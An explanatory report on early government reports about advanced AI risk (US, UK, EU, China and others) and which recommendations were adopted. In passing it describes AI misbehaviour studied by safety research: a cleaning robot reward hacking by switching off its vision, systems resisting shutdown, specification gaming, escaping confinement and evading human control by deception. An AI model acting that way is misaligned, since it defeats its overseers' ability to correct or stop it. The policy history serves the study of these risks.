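# Government reports on advanced AI risk before 2020: what they recommended and what was adopted

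## Why did governments begin to report on advanced AI, and how much force did the reports have?

Between 2016 and 2019, official bodies in the United States, Britain, France, the European Union, Japan and China published their first reports on artificial intelligence (AI). Most of the pages deal with self-driving cars, jobs, privacy and research money. Many of the reports also have a passage, from a paragraph to a chapter long, on what might happen if someone built an AI as capable as a person, or far more capable, and people could not control it. These passages contain some of the first official positions that governments and their advisers took on that danger.

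### The vocabulary

Narrow AI is a system for one task or field, such as translation, film recommendation or chess, and it cannot switch to another. All the AI in use in 2016 was narrow. General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the White House's main report on the subject, used nearly the same wording. JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), written for the Pentagon, also defined AGI as able to sustain long-term goals and intentions of its own.

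Superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds human intelligence in nearly all fields. One hypothetical route to it is an intelligence explosion, in which people build an AI that can design a better one, that AI designs a better one still, and capability quickly rises far beyond human level. The National Science and Technology Council described this process but cautioned that such growth might be impossible, and that machine intelligence might instead keep rising gradually even after it passed ours.

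Value alignment means making a system's goals match what its designers and users intend. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) gives an example of failure. A robot vacuum cleaner that is told to clean up as much dirt as possible, and can empty its own container, will keep dumping the dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again. The robot is following its instruction exactly, but the designers wanted a clean floor.

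Better proofs would not fix this. An engineer can sometimes prove that if the surroundings satisfy assumption φ, the behaviour satisfies requirement ψ. The proof is useless in practice if φ is false, or if ψ is the wrong requirement, as it was for the vacuum cleaner. Nobody can check ψ against a formal statement of what we really want, because nobody has one. Russell and colleagues use the law to show how difficult this is. Even translating a body of law literally into a machine's goals was far out of reach, and would have worked badly anyway, because legislators assume that people with common sense will apply what they write.

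Controllability is the ability of people to oversee, correct and stop a system. A system that picks the actions most likely to complete its task has an incentive to keep people from switching it off, even without malice or self-awareness, because it cannot complete the task while it is off. Researchers call a system without this incentive "corrigible", and in the mid-2010s they were only beginning to work out how to build one.

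### What put the subject before governments

AI researchers considered these questions before any government did, and were mostly unworried. In February 2009 about twenty of them met at Asilomar in California for a panel of their professional society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The group that considered the long-term questions was sceptical of an intelligence explosion and of any large-scale loss of control, but still wanted more research on understanding and checking the behaviour of complex systems.

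In July 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argued that a superintelligent machine would be hard to control and might take over the world in pursuit of whatever goal it had. The book brought the subject to an audience well beyond the small group who had worked on it.

A British government publication took it up within months. The Government Chief Scientific Adviser's annual report for 2014 came with a volume of evidence, in which the chapter *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (Beckstead and Ord, 2014) covered AI alongside engineered diseases. Beckstead and Ord defined an existential risk as one that threatens humanity with early extinction or with the permanent and drastic loss of its potential. They contrasted the Asilomar panel's scepticism with a 2012 survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, in which those who answered put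 the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome from machines that could do most human jobs at about 8 percent. They did not rely heavily on that number, because only 29 people had replied and people who are good at building AI may not be good at predicting its effects on society. The panel didn't convince them either, since it had invited none of the worried researchers and had given no reasons for its confidence. They argued that, on this evidence, nobody could rule the risk out, and that government should include long-term AI risk in its horizon-scanning (the routine search for distant threats).

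That is modest advice, and the evidence behind it came from a small circle. Bostrom had run the survey with a colleague, and Ord worked at the institute Bostrom directed. In the adviser's own report, *Innovation*, Walport and Craig (2014) were more sceptical, warning readers to be careful of the "Pandora's box" argument that a new technology leads by unforeseen steps to a threat to the species. They nonetheless cited the chapter and agreed that for this narrow class of risk "we must constantly scan the horizon", though they did not mention AI at that point. The 2014 report is therefore a forerunner because of its evidence volume, whose contributors spoke for themselves and not for the government.

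On 11 January 2015, Galef (2015), in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, announced an open letter for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. The institute's letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is short and mild. It recommends research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and sums up the aim as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". An attached document by Russell and his co-authors, under the same title, lists the research. The letter was hard to ignore because its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun, the three founders of DeepMind, the president of the field's main society, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk.

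Officials did not always read the letter closely. JASON told the Pentagon that it "cautioned against dire consequences", then cited Hawking's remark that full AI could end the human race and Musk's that AI is our biggest existential threat. Both men had made those remarks elsewhere, and the letter itself refers only to "potential pitfalls". Grouping it with their remarks made it easier to present the letter as opposed to mainstream computer science, even though many mainstream computer scientists had signed it.

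In March 2016 AlphaGo, a DeepMind program, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. People drew opposite lessons from the match. One was that AI was progressing faster than expected. The other was that a narrow system could win at a game that, as JASON noted, many had thought would require something like general intelligence. The JASON scientists took the second lesson and saw no sign of a revolution in AGI to match the one in AI. A House of Commons committee opened its inquiry on 22 March, a week after the last game, according to the dates in the UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry* (2016), though the timing may be coincidence. The White House chartered its AI subcommittee in May.

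By then, people who worried about long-term risk were contributing to the official process. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016), from a hearing on 24 May, lists a joint written submission from four organisations, including Bostrom's institute and the Future of Life Institute.

### The finding that there was no imminent threat

The most useful source for anyone in government who wanted reassurance was Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which plans to assemble a panel of experts about every five years for at least a century. The first panel, seventeen members led by the computer scientist Peter Stone, published *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* on 1 September 2016. The panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind", reasoning that nobody had developed machines with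 self-sustaining long-term goals and intent, and that nobody was likely to in the near future. Four months later, JASON quoted the passage at length and presented it as the consensus of prominent researchers.

The finding is weaker evidence than its later use suggests, because it is the opinion of well-placed experts on a question they had not set out to investigate. Loss of control had been on the study's agenda from the start. *Reflections and Framing* (Horvitz, 2014), the founder's memo, asks whether such outcomes are possible, how they might come about and what research would help. But the committee above the panel asked it to describe AI's likely influence on a typical North American city up to 2030. *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (Grosz and Stone, 2018) explains that the panel concentrated on specialised systems and chose to give little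 weight to views it thought too optimistic or too pessimistic.

The panel's reason also misses part of the concern. The shutdown problem that Russell and his co-authors described arises in a machine that somebody else has given a task, even if the machine has no goals of its own. The panel also dismissed only an "imminent" threat, which is consistent with nearly everything the open letter had asked for. At least four of the seventeen panel members (Erik Brynjolfsson, Oren Etzioni, Kevin Leyton-Brown and David Parkes) had signed that letter, so the two documents did not come from rival camps.

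Grosz and Stone also believe that the study helped shape the White House's workshops on AI and the reports that followed. The published text is doubtful as an influence on the workshops, because the White House held them between May and July 2016, before the study came out. The evidence is firmer for the main report, which cites the study, though the citation is for the history of the field.

### What kind of document, and who had to answer it

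An official report can bind a government to a good deal or to nothing at all, depending on who wrote it and for whom.

The White House report of October 2016 came from the National Science and Technology Council, through which the executive branch coordinates science policy, so its officials were largely advising their own agencies. They could act quickly if they chose, but nobody owed them a formal reply, and the next president could abandon the report's recommendations. An accompanying plan, the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, set priorities for federally funded research, though Congress decides how much money agencies have.

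Parliamentary committees work from outside the government. They take evidence and publish conclusions, which the government may have to answer but can reject. British ministers are expected to reply within two months, by convention, not statute. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* came out on 12 October 2016, the same day as the White House report, and Parliament published the government's response three months later, on 16 January 2017. A House of Lords committee followed with a longer inquiry in 2018, under the same convention. France's parliamentary office for science and technology, whose members come from both chambers, reported in March 2017, but French ministers had no comparable duty to respond. The European Parliament cannot propose laws, but it can formally ask the European Commission to do so, as it did in a resolution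 on robots in February 2017. The Commission must give reasons if it declines.

Some reports came from outside experts, whose advice governments were free to use or ignore. A Pentagon research office sponsored the study by JASON, a group of independent scientists. The European Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group, which issued ethics guidelines in April 2019.

A national strategy carries more force, because the government itself adopts it and directs ministries to act. China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued one in July 2017. International principles carry the least force, because they state what governments agree is right but set no penalty for ignoring it. An expert conference under Japan's communications ministry drafted a set for AI developers in July 2017, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted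 its own in May 2019.

The reports that gave more attention to general AI did not have more force. JASON's study had AGI in its title but was not binding, while China's State Council, which could give orders, mentioned general AI only in passing.

### Three grades of adoption

Because the documents differ so much, "the government adopted it" can mean several things, and it helps to fix the words.

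A recommendation is *accepted* if the government agreed to it in its reply, and *carried out* if the body it was addressed to took the recommended action. Ministers can accept a proposal and then do nothing about it, and an agency can carry one out without anyone having formally agreed to it. A recommendation as vague as "monitor developments" is easy to accept and almost impossible not to carry out.

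The last and weakest grade, *later matched*, is for a recommendation that a later measure resembles, where no document links the two. It is also the easiest to mistake for success. For example, the European Parliament's 2017 resolution asked for a Union-wide register of advanced robots, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 provides for a database of high-risk AI systems. The Act might well have included a database without the resolution, because the EU had also legislated for a database of medical devices in 2017, and the Commission modelled much of the Act on product-safety law of that type. Claiming more than a match would require evidence, such as a citation in the proposal or a statement by someone who drafted it.

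The main documents, in order of date:

| Body and document | Date | Type | General AI discussed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Chief Scientific Adviser: annual report (Walport and Craig) | November 2014 | Adviser's report (forerunner) | In the evidence volume |
| National Science and Technology Council: main AI report | 12 October 2016 | Executive report | Yes |
| US research and development plan | October 2016, updated June 2019 | Research plan | Yes |
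| House of Commons Science and Technology Committee | 12 October 2016 | Parliamentary inquiry | Briefly |
| JASON | January 2017 | Outside advisers | Yes |
| European Parliament: resolution on robots | February 2017 | Parliamentary request for legislation | Briefly |
| French parliamentary office for science and technology | March 2017 | Parliamentary inquiry | Yes |
| China's State Council: AI development plan | July 2017 | National strategy | In passing |
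| Japan: draft guidelines for AI developers | July 2017 | Non-binding principles | In passing |
| House of Lords AI committee | April 2018 | Parliamentary inquiry | Briefly |
| EU High-Level Expert Group: ethics guidelines | April 2019 | Outside advisers | In passing |
| OECD: AI principles | May 2019 | Non-binding principles | No |

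## What did the White House recommend in 2016, and what became of it?

The National Science and Technology Council published its report on 12 October 2016, 100 days before Donald Trump replaced Barack Obama as president. The council's Committee on Technology had already reviewed and agreed with the text, so agencies could have started work the next day.

### How officials wrote the report

In May 2016 the council chartered a Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence. Its members came from twenty departments and agencies, including the CIA and the National Security Agency, and seven White House offices. One of its co-chairs was Michael Garris, a scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. In his 2017 slides, *National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence*, Garris dates the drafting to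 between May and September. The subcommittee was therefore already drafting while the government was still asking for public comment.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) ran that consultation. Its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016) lists four planned public workshops, but OSTP held five, which more than 2,000 people attended. OSTP issued the request in June and accepted responses until 22 July. The White House (2016) released the 161 responses in early September. They came from companies, professional societies, universities and campaigners, who disagreed about whether superintelligence deserved officials' attention.

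The workshop that matters most here took place on 28 June at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, on "AI Technology, Safety, and Control". One speaker was Dario Amodei, first author of a new paper called *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and the council reprinted a long passage from it. The paper imagines a cleaning robot and asks what could go wrong:

- The robot might knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster (a negative side effect).
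- If its reward depends on finding no mess, it might switch off its own vision (reward hacking).
- It has to learn to throw away sweet wrappers but keep stray phones, without asking a person every time (scalable oversight).
- It should experiment with mopping, but never by putting a wet mop into an electrical socket (safe exploration).
- Habits that it learned on a factory floor might be dangerous in an office (distributional shift).

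None of these failures requires a machine as clever as a person, and the council treated them as engineering problems on which it thought researchers were making slow progress. But people who worried about superintelligence were working on some of the same problems. MIRI, a research institute concerned with the long-term danger, included a selection of the responses in its *White House submissions and report on AI safety*. One of them, from Nick Bostrom's institute at Oxford, proposed four research topics for "addressing long term concerns". Two of these, scalable oversight and reward hacking, are on Amodei's list, and the council's pages on safety and control cover them. Those pages leave out the other two topics, which are closer to the fear of losing control. They are the shutdown problem, which the institute called interruptibility, and learning what users value without being told.

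### Little impact on current policy

The council discussed general AI itself in about a page. It wrote that a "broad chasm" separated existing systems from general AI, and that decades of attempts to reach general AI by widening narrow AI had made little progress. It agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away.

The officials then described two possible outcomes. In the "dystopian" one, an intelligence explosion produces machines that people can neither understand nor control, and humanity ends up "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". The officials associated this view with science fiction and with statements by "some influential industry leaders". In the other, which they attributed to "many researchers", AI systems work safely as people's helpers, trainers and teammates. The contrast was unfair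 to the researchers who had signed the 2015 open letter, many of whom hoped for the second outcome and wanted research because they did not think it would come about by itself.

The Committee on Technology concluded that long-term worries about superintelligence should have "little impact" on what the government did at the time, because it should adopt almost the same policies in the near and medium term whether or not the fears were justified. The committee still wanted investment in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them, and it thought prudence required "some attention" to the possibility of harmful superintelligence.

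MIRI called the result "very promising", which shows how little groups like it had expected from a government. It also quoted an interview Obama had just given to *Wired*. Obama thought general AI was still a reasonably long way off and had told his national security team to worry more about nearer dangers. But he saw "some prudence in thinking about benchmarks" that would show a later generation when general intelligence was approaching. The council made recommendations based on the same idea.

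### The recommendations that bear on advanced AI

None of the 23 recommendations mentions general AI or superintelligence. Most are about open data, hiring, drones, self-driving cars and fairness. Seven are connected with advanced AI, but only through their subject or the surrounding text, so a later official who read only the list at the back of the report could easily have missed the connection.

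Recommendations 10, 11 and 12 come from a passage on monitoring progress. Officials had asked researchers how a government could recognise milestones, especially ones that might show that general AI was approaching. Under Recommendation 10, the subcommittee was to monitor AI, report regularly to senior members of the administration, and revise its list of milestones as expert opinion changed. It was also to "consider" reporting to the public when appropriate. Under Recommendation 11, the government was to watch for the same milestones in other countries, so that it would have early warning if a development abroad required a change in American policy.

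Recommendation 12 asked industry to keep the government informed about its general progress, including how likely it was to reach milestones soon. In 2016 academics and commercial laboratories did most of the basic research and regularly published it, so anyone could follow the field. The officials warned that if competition made the laboratories more secretive, monitoring might become harder and public concern might grow. They proposed no remedy beyond asking companies to cooperate.

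Recommendation 19 called on AI professionals, safety professionals and their societies to keep working towards "a mature field of AI safety engineering". The reasoning was that an engineering field tends to begin as a craft of talented amateurs, becomes a trade with rules of thumb, and matures when trained professionals work from established theory. People who build bridges, aircraft and power stations had reached the last stage and could argue from evidence that a design was safe, while much of machine learning was still closer to the first. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence had asked for such a discipline, and for money to fund research in it, in its response to OSTP. The recommendation did not include the funding.

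Two recommendations concerned diplomacy. Recommendation 20 was that the government write a single strategy for international engagement on AI and list the topics that needed it. Recommendation 21 was that it exchange more information with other governments, international bodies, companies and universities, and collaborate more on research. The State Department's list of issues to watch consisted of privacy, the safety of autonomous vehicles and long-term employment, and did not include loss of control.

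Recommendation 23 was that the government finish a single policy on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, consistent with international humanitarian law. A weapon can pick its own targets without general intelligence, but autonomous weapons were the one area where American officials already had binding rules on how much a machine may do without a person.

| No. | Addressed to | Request | Outcome by late 2026 |
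|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | The AI subcommittee | Monitor AI, report on milestones | No published report known; later matched in part by a duty in the 2020 Act |
| 11 | The government | Monitor other countries | Later matched |
| 12 | Industry | Keep the government informed | Later matched, by compulsory reporting and then by voluntary agreements |
| 19 | AI and safety professionals | Build a mature field of safety engineering | Partly carried out |
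| 20 | The government | One international strategy and a list of topics | Later matched in part |
| 21 | The government | Deepen international engagement | Carried out, though the request was vague |
| 23 | The government | One policy on autonomous weapons | Not carried out, on the public record |

### The missing milestone report

Recommendation 10 largely repeated an existing plan. OSTP's request for information had announced in June that the subcommittee would monitor advances and milestones. In October the council recommended that its subcommittee do this, and added that it should report regularly to senior leaders and keep a list of milestones up to date.

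The subcommittee survived the change of president in January 2017, at least for a while. Garris dates its charter from 6 May 2016 to 31 July 2017 and names himself and Daniel Oates, a State Department official, as co-chairs. Ed Felten, the White House technology official who was co-chair when the report came out, is no longer listed. One of the subcommittee's seven functions was to report to federal officials on AI in government and the private sector. Garris still included milestones in his summary of the 2016 recommendations, but his account of the subcommittee's continuing work is about research coordination, which included carrying out the companion research plan and work on standards, testing and reliability.

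No milestone report by the subcommittee is publicly known, but the subcommittee could well have sent a private memorandum, since its members included the CIA and the NSA and the council had asked it only to consider publication. By contrast, recommendation 15, the only one of the 23 with a deadline, asked the president's office for a follow-up report on automation and jobs by the end of the year, and OSTP published it in December 2016.

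In May 2018 the Trump administration created a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which ranked higher than the subcommittee and included the heads of the main research agencies. The National Science and Technology Council's charter for the committee lists five functions, which cover coordinating research, setting priorities, encouraging agency programmes and opening up federal data and computers. None of the five mentions milestones or general AI.

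The old subcommittee was then revived. Defense One's *Here’s What the White House’s AI Committee Will Focus On* (2018) reported that the Select Committee had established it at its first meeting in June, as an "operations and implementation arm". NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, described it more exactly as "recently reconstituted". So there is documentary evidence that the subcommittee carried over from one administration to the other, but none that its monitoring duty did.

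The new administration was willing to credit its predecessor on research. In the same notice, NITRD announced that it was forming a working group on AI research, which it said carried out a recommendation of the 2016 research plan. The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *NSTC Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence November 2018 Update* (2018) summarises the instructions that the Select Committee gave the subcommittee and the working group that November. The working group was to redraft the research plan and find a way to track how agencies implemented it, whereas in 2016 the council had wanted officials to monitor the progress of AI itself.

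Congress required federal AI coordination by law in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which took effect on 1 January 2021 as part of a large defence bill. The act called for an interagency committee, whose duties are set out in the U.S. Code's *Coordination by Interagency Committee*: coordinating programmes, writing a strategic plan and updating it at least every three years, and proposing and reporting on budgets. Those duties again do not include watching for milestones.

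Congress later gave a similar job to a panel of outside experts. The U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* requires the panel to advise the president on thirteen matters, one of which is the state of the science, "including progress toward artificial general intelligence". The panel must report to the president and to committees of Congress at least every three years. This is the closest thing in American law to recommendation 10, and it goes further by naming AGI. But the law doesn't mention the 2016 report, so it counts only as a later match. It is also weaker, because the council had wanted officials, some with access to secret intelligence, to report regularly to their own leaders. Congress instead asked outsiders from universities, companies, nonprofits and federal laboratories, and made AGI only part of one of their thirteen topics.

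The panel, the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), gave that half-line little attention. It began work in 2022, after the legal deadline for its first report had passed. In January 2025 it drafted advice for the incoming administration, *NAIAC Insights for the Administration of President Donald J. Trump*. The draft has ten headings, including education, health, small business and law enforcement, but none for progress towards AGI.

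### Safety engineering, diplomacy and weapons

The professionals addressed in the council's recommendation 19 carried out part of it. From 2018 a yearly workshop on AI safety engineering brought machine-learning researchers together with people who certify aircraft, railways and industrial machinery, and from 2019 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence hosted a similar one. There is no evidence that the White House caused either. Many of the people involved worked in Europe, and carmakers had their own reasons to want work on the subject.

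The government's main contribution was NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and reducing the risks of an AI system. Congress ordered it in the 2020 Act, and NIST published it in January 2023. Lynne Parker, who directed the White House office that the Act created, described the work in progress in *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2022), listing common definitions, standards, case studies and methods for assessing whether a system is trustworthy. These are standard in mature engineering fields, but they don't include a theory of why the methods work, and in its draft of January 2025 the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee was still asking for investment in the basic science of AI safety. The recommendation therefore seems to have been partly carried out.

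Recommendation 21 was easy to satisfy because international engagement continued under each president, but the choice of partners shifted. In 2016 the council wanted to work with foreign governments in general. EPIC's *White House Establishes AI Advisory Committee* (2018), a notice from an American privacy group, lists leading "international AI negotiations" among the White House's goals for the Select Committee. However, the committee's charter did not name the State Department, which had co-chaired the earlier subcommittee, as a member. By 2022 Parker was describing engagement with "like-minded" allies. In 2023 President Biden broadened the range of partners again when he committed the government to promoting AI safety principles with other nations, "including our competitors".

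The single strategy that recommendation 20 called for is harder to find. The closest match is the Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025. One of its three parts, on diplomacy and security, covers exporting American AI to allies, limiting sales of advanced chips to rivals, and resisting Chinese influence in international bodies. This is a government-wide position on international AI policy, roughly the form the council wanted, but it aims to win a competition, and nothing connects it to the 2016 recommendation.

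In 2016, the National Science and Technology Council described talks already under way between agencies on a government-wide policy for autonomous weapons, and recommended that the government "complete" that policy. At the time, a 2012 Defense Department directive required senior officials to review any weapon that could select and attack targets with lethal force by itself, before formal development and again before use in the field. The Defense Department revised the directive in January 2023, and the following month the State Department launched a political declaration on responsible military use of AI, which other countries could join. However, the directive applies only to the Defense Department, and the declaration is not binding. On the public record, the recommendation failed, though an unpublished government-wide policy could exist.

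### From asking companies to requiring reports, and back

The warning about secrecy came true in stages. In March 2023 OpenAI published a technical report on GPT-4 that left out the model's size, its training data and the computing power used, citing competition and safety. People could no longer monitor the frontier of AI by reading papers.

In October of that year President Biden went well beyond recommendation 12. His Executive Order 14110, whose text is in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024), relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. He ordered the Commerce Department to require reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a potential "dual-use foundation model", meaning a large general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security or public health. The order's three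 examples of such a threat were making it much easier for non-experts to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight" by deception. The legal definition therefore included loss of control, which the council had treated as a speculative long-term matter seven years earlier.

Companies had to tell the government what models they were training, how they protected them from theft, and who held the finished models' weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour). They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Until NIST wrote guidance for those tests, the reports had to include any results on weapons, hacking, influence over real events and whether a model could copy itself.

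Under the order, the duty provisionally applied to models trained with more than 10^26 mathematical operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners also had to report any computing cluster that had fast enough internal connections and could theoretically perform 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that speed, running at its theoretical maximum, would perform 10^26 operations in about twelve days. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the 10^26 threshold.

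A computing threshold is easy to check and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about what counts as progress, but it doesn't measure what the council had asked about. In Recommendation 12, the council wanted companies to say how close they were to capability milestones. The order instead required them to report on inputs, security and test results, with no forecast. Although the order came unusually close to the recommendation, Biden did not present it as fulfilling older advice. Its statement of principles credits NIST's framework and a 2022 White House document on civil rights, and its reporting section rests on the Defense Production Act. Neither section mentions the 2016 report.

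The same order also bears on recommendation 11. Biden told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer who used their computers to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Those reports would have given officials some information about foreign developers' work, but only about developers who rented American computers.

The Commerce Department began collecting information under the reporting requirement in early 2024 and proposed a permanent rule for quarterly reports that September. It had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The general requirement for developers to report ended before the release of the first models widely thought to have taken more than 10^26 operations to train.

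The government could still test advanced models, but only with the companies' consent. In November 2023, days after Biden's order, the Commerce Department had announced a US AI Safety Institute inside NIST to do this testing. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give it access to major new models before and after release. The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee urged the new administration to establish the institute in law and give it more money. The administration kept the institute but in June 2025 renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety". The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, described the centre's work as a matter of national security and American competitiveness. CAISI would still make voluntary agreements with companies and test their models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

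In the Action Plan of July 2025, CAISI also received a task that closely resembles recommendation 11: assessing the capabilities of American and rival AI systems and the state of international competition. That September it published a comparison in which it judged models from the Chinese company DeepSeek to be behind leading American ones. The council had asked in 2016 for monitoring of other countries' progress, but had not specified that a named body should do it or that the results should be public. Again, no document links CAISI's task to the recommendation. Congress could still make some of this work permanent. The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), the background paper for a hearing in January 2026, describes the hearing as preparation for renewing the 2020 Act.

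The latest arrangement with industry is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed on 29 September 2026. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in "What's In A Name?" (November 2026) that Trump had told federal agencies on the same day to use "Super Intelligence" as their term for AI of every kind. The term therefore covers even a spam filter, whereas officials in 2016 had used it for hypothetical machines that they thought should have little impact on policy.

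The commitments are more concrete. According to Reuters, in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor" (December 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have until 31 December to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. Like recommendation 12, the accord relies on companies' willingness, but it adds a third party to check them, which the council did not ask for. An auditor can establish whether a company follows its own controls without telling the government how close that company is to general AI, and it is too early to know how much of the auditors' findings will reach officials.

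## What safety research did the US research plans call for, and was it funded?

*The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), by the National Science and Technology Council, accompanied the White House's main report of October 2016. A task force of staff from the agencies that fund research wrote it for those agencies. Its two chairs were Lynne Parker, then at the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic computer science, and Jason Matheny, director of IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies. The plan goes further on long-term safety than the main report does. This may be because Matheny had earlier worked at Nick Bostrom's institute in Oxford, though the published text doesn't credit passages to individuals.

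The task force was instructed to focus on research that industry was unlikely to fund. It assumed that companies would keep investing in AI but would neglect some important work because everyone would share the benefits, including competitors who had paid nothing. On the same reasoning, the National Science and Technology Council asked the government in Recommendation 13 of the main report to prioritize basic and long-term AI research. The argument fits safety research well, since a reliable way of controlling an AI system would be useful to every developer. Federal agencies spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, and even a small share of that would have been a lot of money for AI safety, which was then a tiny field.

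### Two sentences on long-term safety

The plan contains seven strategies, and Strategy 4 is to "ensure the safety and security of AI systems". Citing a Pentagon presentation on autonomous systems, the officials gave four reasons why this is difficult:

- Complex environments: a system may face so many possible situations that nobody can test them all, and it will meet some that its designers never considered.
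- Emergent behaviour: a system that keeps learning after its release may change in ways that are hard to predict.
- Goal misspecification: human goals are hard to translate into computer instructions, so the programmed goal may differ from the intended one.
- Human-machine interaction: people respond to the same machine in different ways, and the differences can affect safety.

Of these, goal misspecification, which was the robot vacuum cleaner's problem, concerns value alignment most directly.

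The officials wanted more investment in five areas. Four of them (explaining a system's results, building trust, checking that systems work, and defending them against attack) matter for AI of any ability. They divided checking into verification, which establishes that a system meets its formal specification, and validation, which establishes that it meets the user's needs. The vacuum cleaner would fail validation even though it meets its specification.

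The fifth area was long-term safety and value alignment, which the officials covered in two sentences. They wrote that AI systems may eventually become capable of "recursive self-improvement", in which the software, rather than a human programmer, makes substantial changes to its own code. After such changes, the running version is no longer the one people tested. The officials called for four lines of research in response.

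A built-in self-monitoring check would compare a system's behaviour with its designers' original goals. Confinement would keep a system from escaping while people were still evaluating it. Value learning would have a system infer what its users want, so that nobody had to specify the goal correctly in advance. The officials also wanted "value frameworks" that a system provably could not alter by modifying itself.

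This last item is safe only if value learning, or something like it, has already succeeded, because a framework that provably resists change would preserve a mistaken goal as well as a correct one, and might make the mistake harder to fix. None of the four lines calls for a machine that lets people correct it or switch it off. The officials came closest in their passage on trust, where they said that the complex systems people trust, such as the manual controls of a vehicle, tend to be "recoverable", meaning that the user can take back control.

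The list was unusual for a government document, and so were some of the sources the task force cited. They included *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the research agenda by Russell and his co-authors, and a survey of possible responses to "catastrophic AGI risk", co-written by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. These citations were consistent with the main report's position that such worries should have little impact on policy but that some research on them was acceptable.

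Strategy 4 had no budget, responsible agency or deadline. The plan ended with two formal recommendations, to create a framework for coordinating AI research and to study the research workforce. Neither required agencies to fund work on value alignment.

### What the later editions changed

The first Trump administration kept the two sentences. In August 2018 it told its Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence to update the plan, and nearly 50 organisations and individuals sent comments, none of which called for removing a strategy. The new edition, the National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019), reprints the passage on long-term safety word for word. This does not necessarily show support for the passage, because officials kept most of the 2016 text and put their new material in a box at the start of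 each strategy. The passage could have survived without anyone defending it.

The box for Strategy 4 focused on attacks. Researchers had shown that an attacker could make an AI system misbehave by subtly changing its inputs, make it learn the wrong thing by corrupting its training data, or use the model to recover private information from that data. The officials admitted that technical solutions "remain elusive". They called for algorithms with provable guarantees against whole classes of attacker, and for attention to safety from a system's design through monitoring after its release.

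These are real problems, but each involves somebody who wants the system to fail, whereas the vacuum cleaner fails in ordinary use. The box covers more than attackers, though. The officials also asked for ways to evaluate and contain AI as it grows more capable, and for new ways to measure the safety of "increasingly powerful systems".

The Biden administration rewrote Strategy 4 more thoroughly in the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update*, published in May 2023, two months after the release of GPT-4. The update said that long-term risks remained, including "the existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence", which might come about "through self-modifying AI or other means". It also warned of specification gaming, in which a system learns to meet its numerical target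 without doing the task the target was meant to measure, and of unpredictable large-scale harm once AI is deeply entangled in daily life.

The 2023 plan called for "additional research" in response. Strategy 4 no longer includes the four lines of research from 2016, and the closest replacement is a mention of "metrics for goal alignment" among the open questions in AI security. The request is therefore vaguer than in 2016, even though the warning is graver. An NSF official could have turned the 2016 list into a call for proposals fairly easily, but would have had to start almost from scratch with the 2023 text.

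| Edition | Long-term danger | Research requested |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | AI that rewrites its own software | Self-monitoring, confinement, value learning, stable value frameworks |
| 2019 | Same text | Same four lines; much more on attacks, and some on containment |
| 2023 | Existential risk from general AI; specification gaming; entanglement | "Additional research" |

Strategy 1 in all three editions also encouraged research towards general-purpose AI. The government therefore proposed to support both the capability and ways to control it, and in 2023 it was much more specific about the capability.

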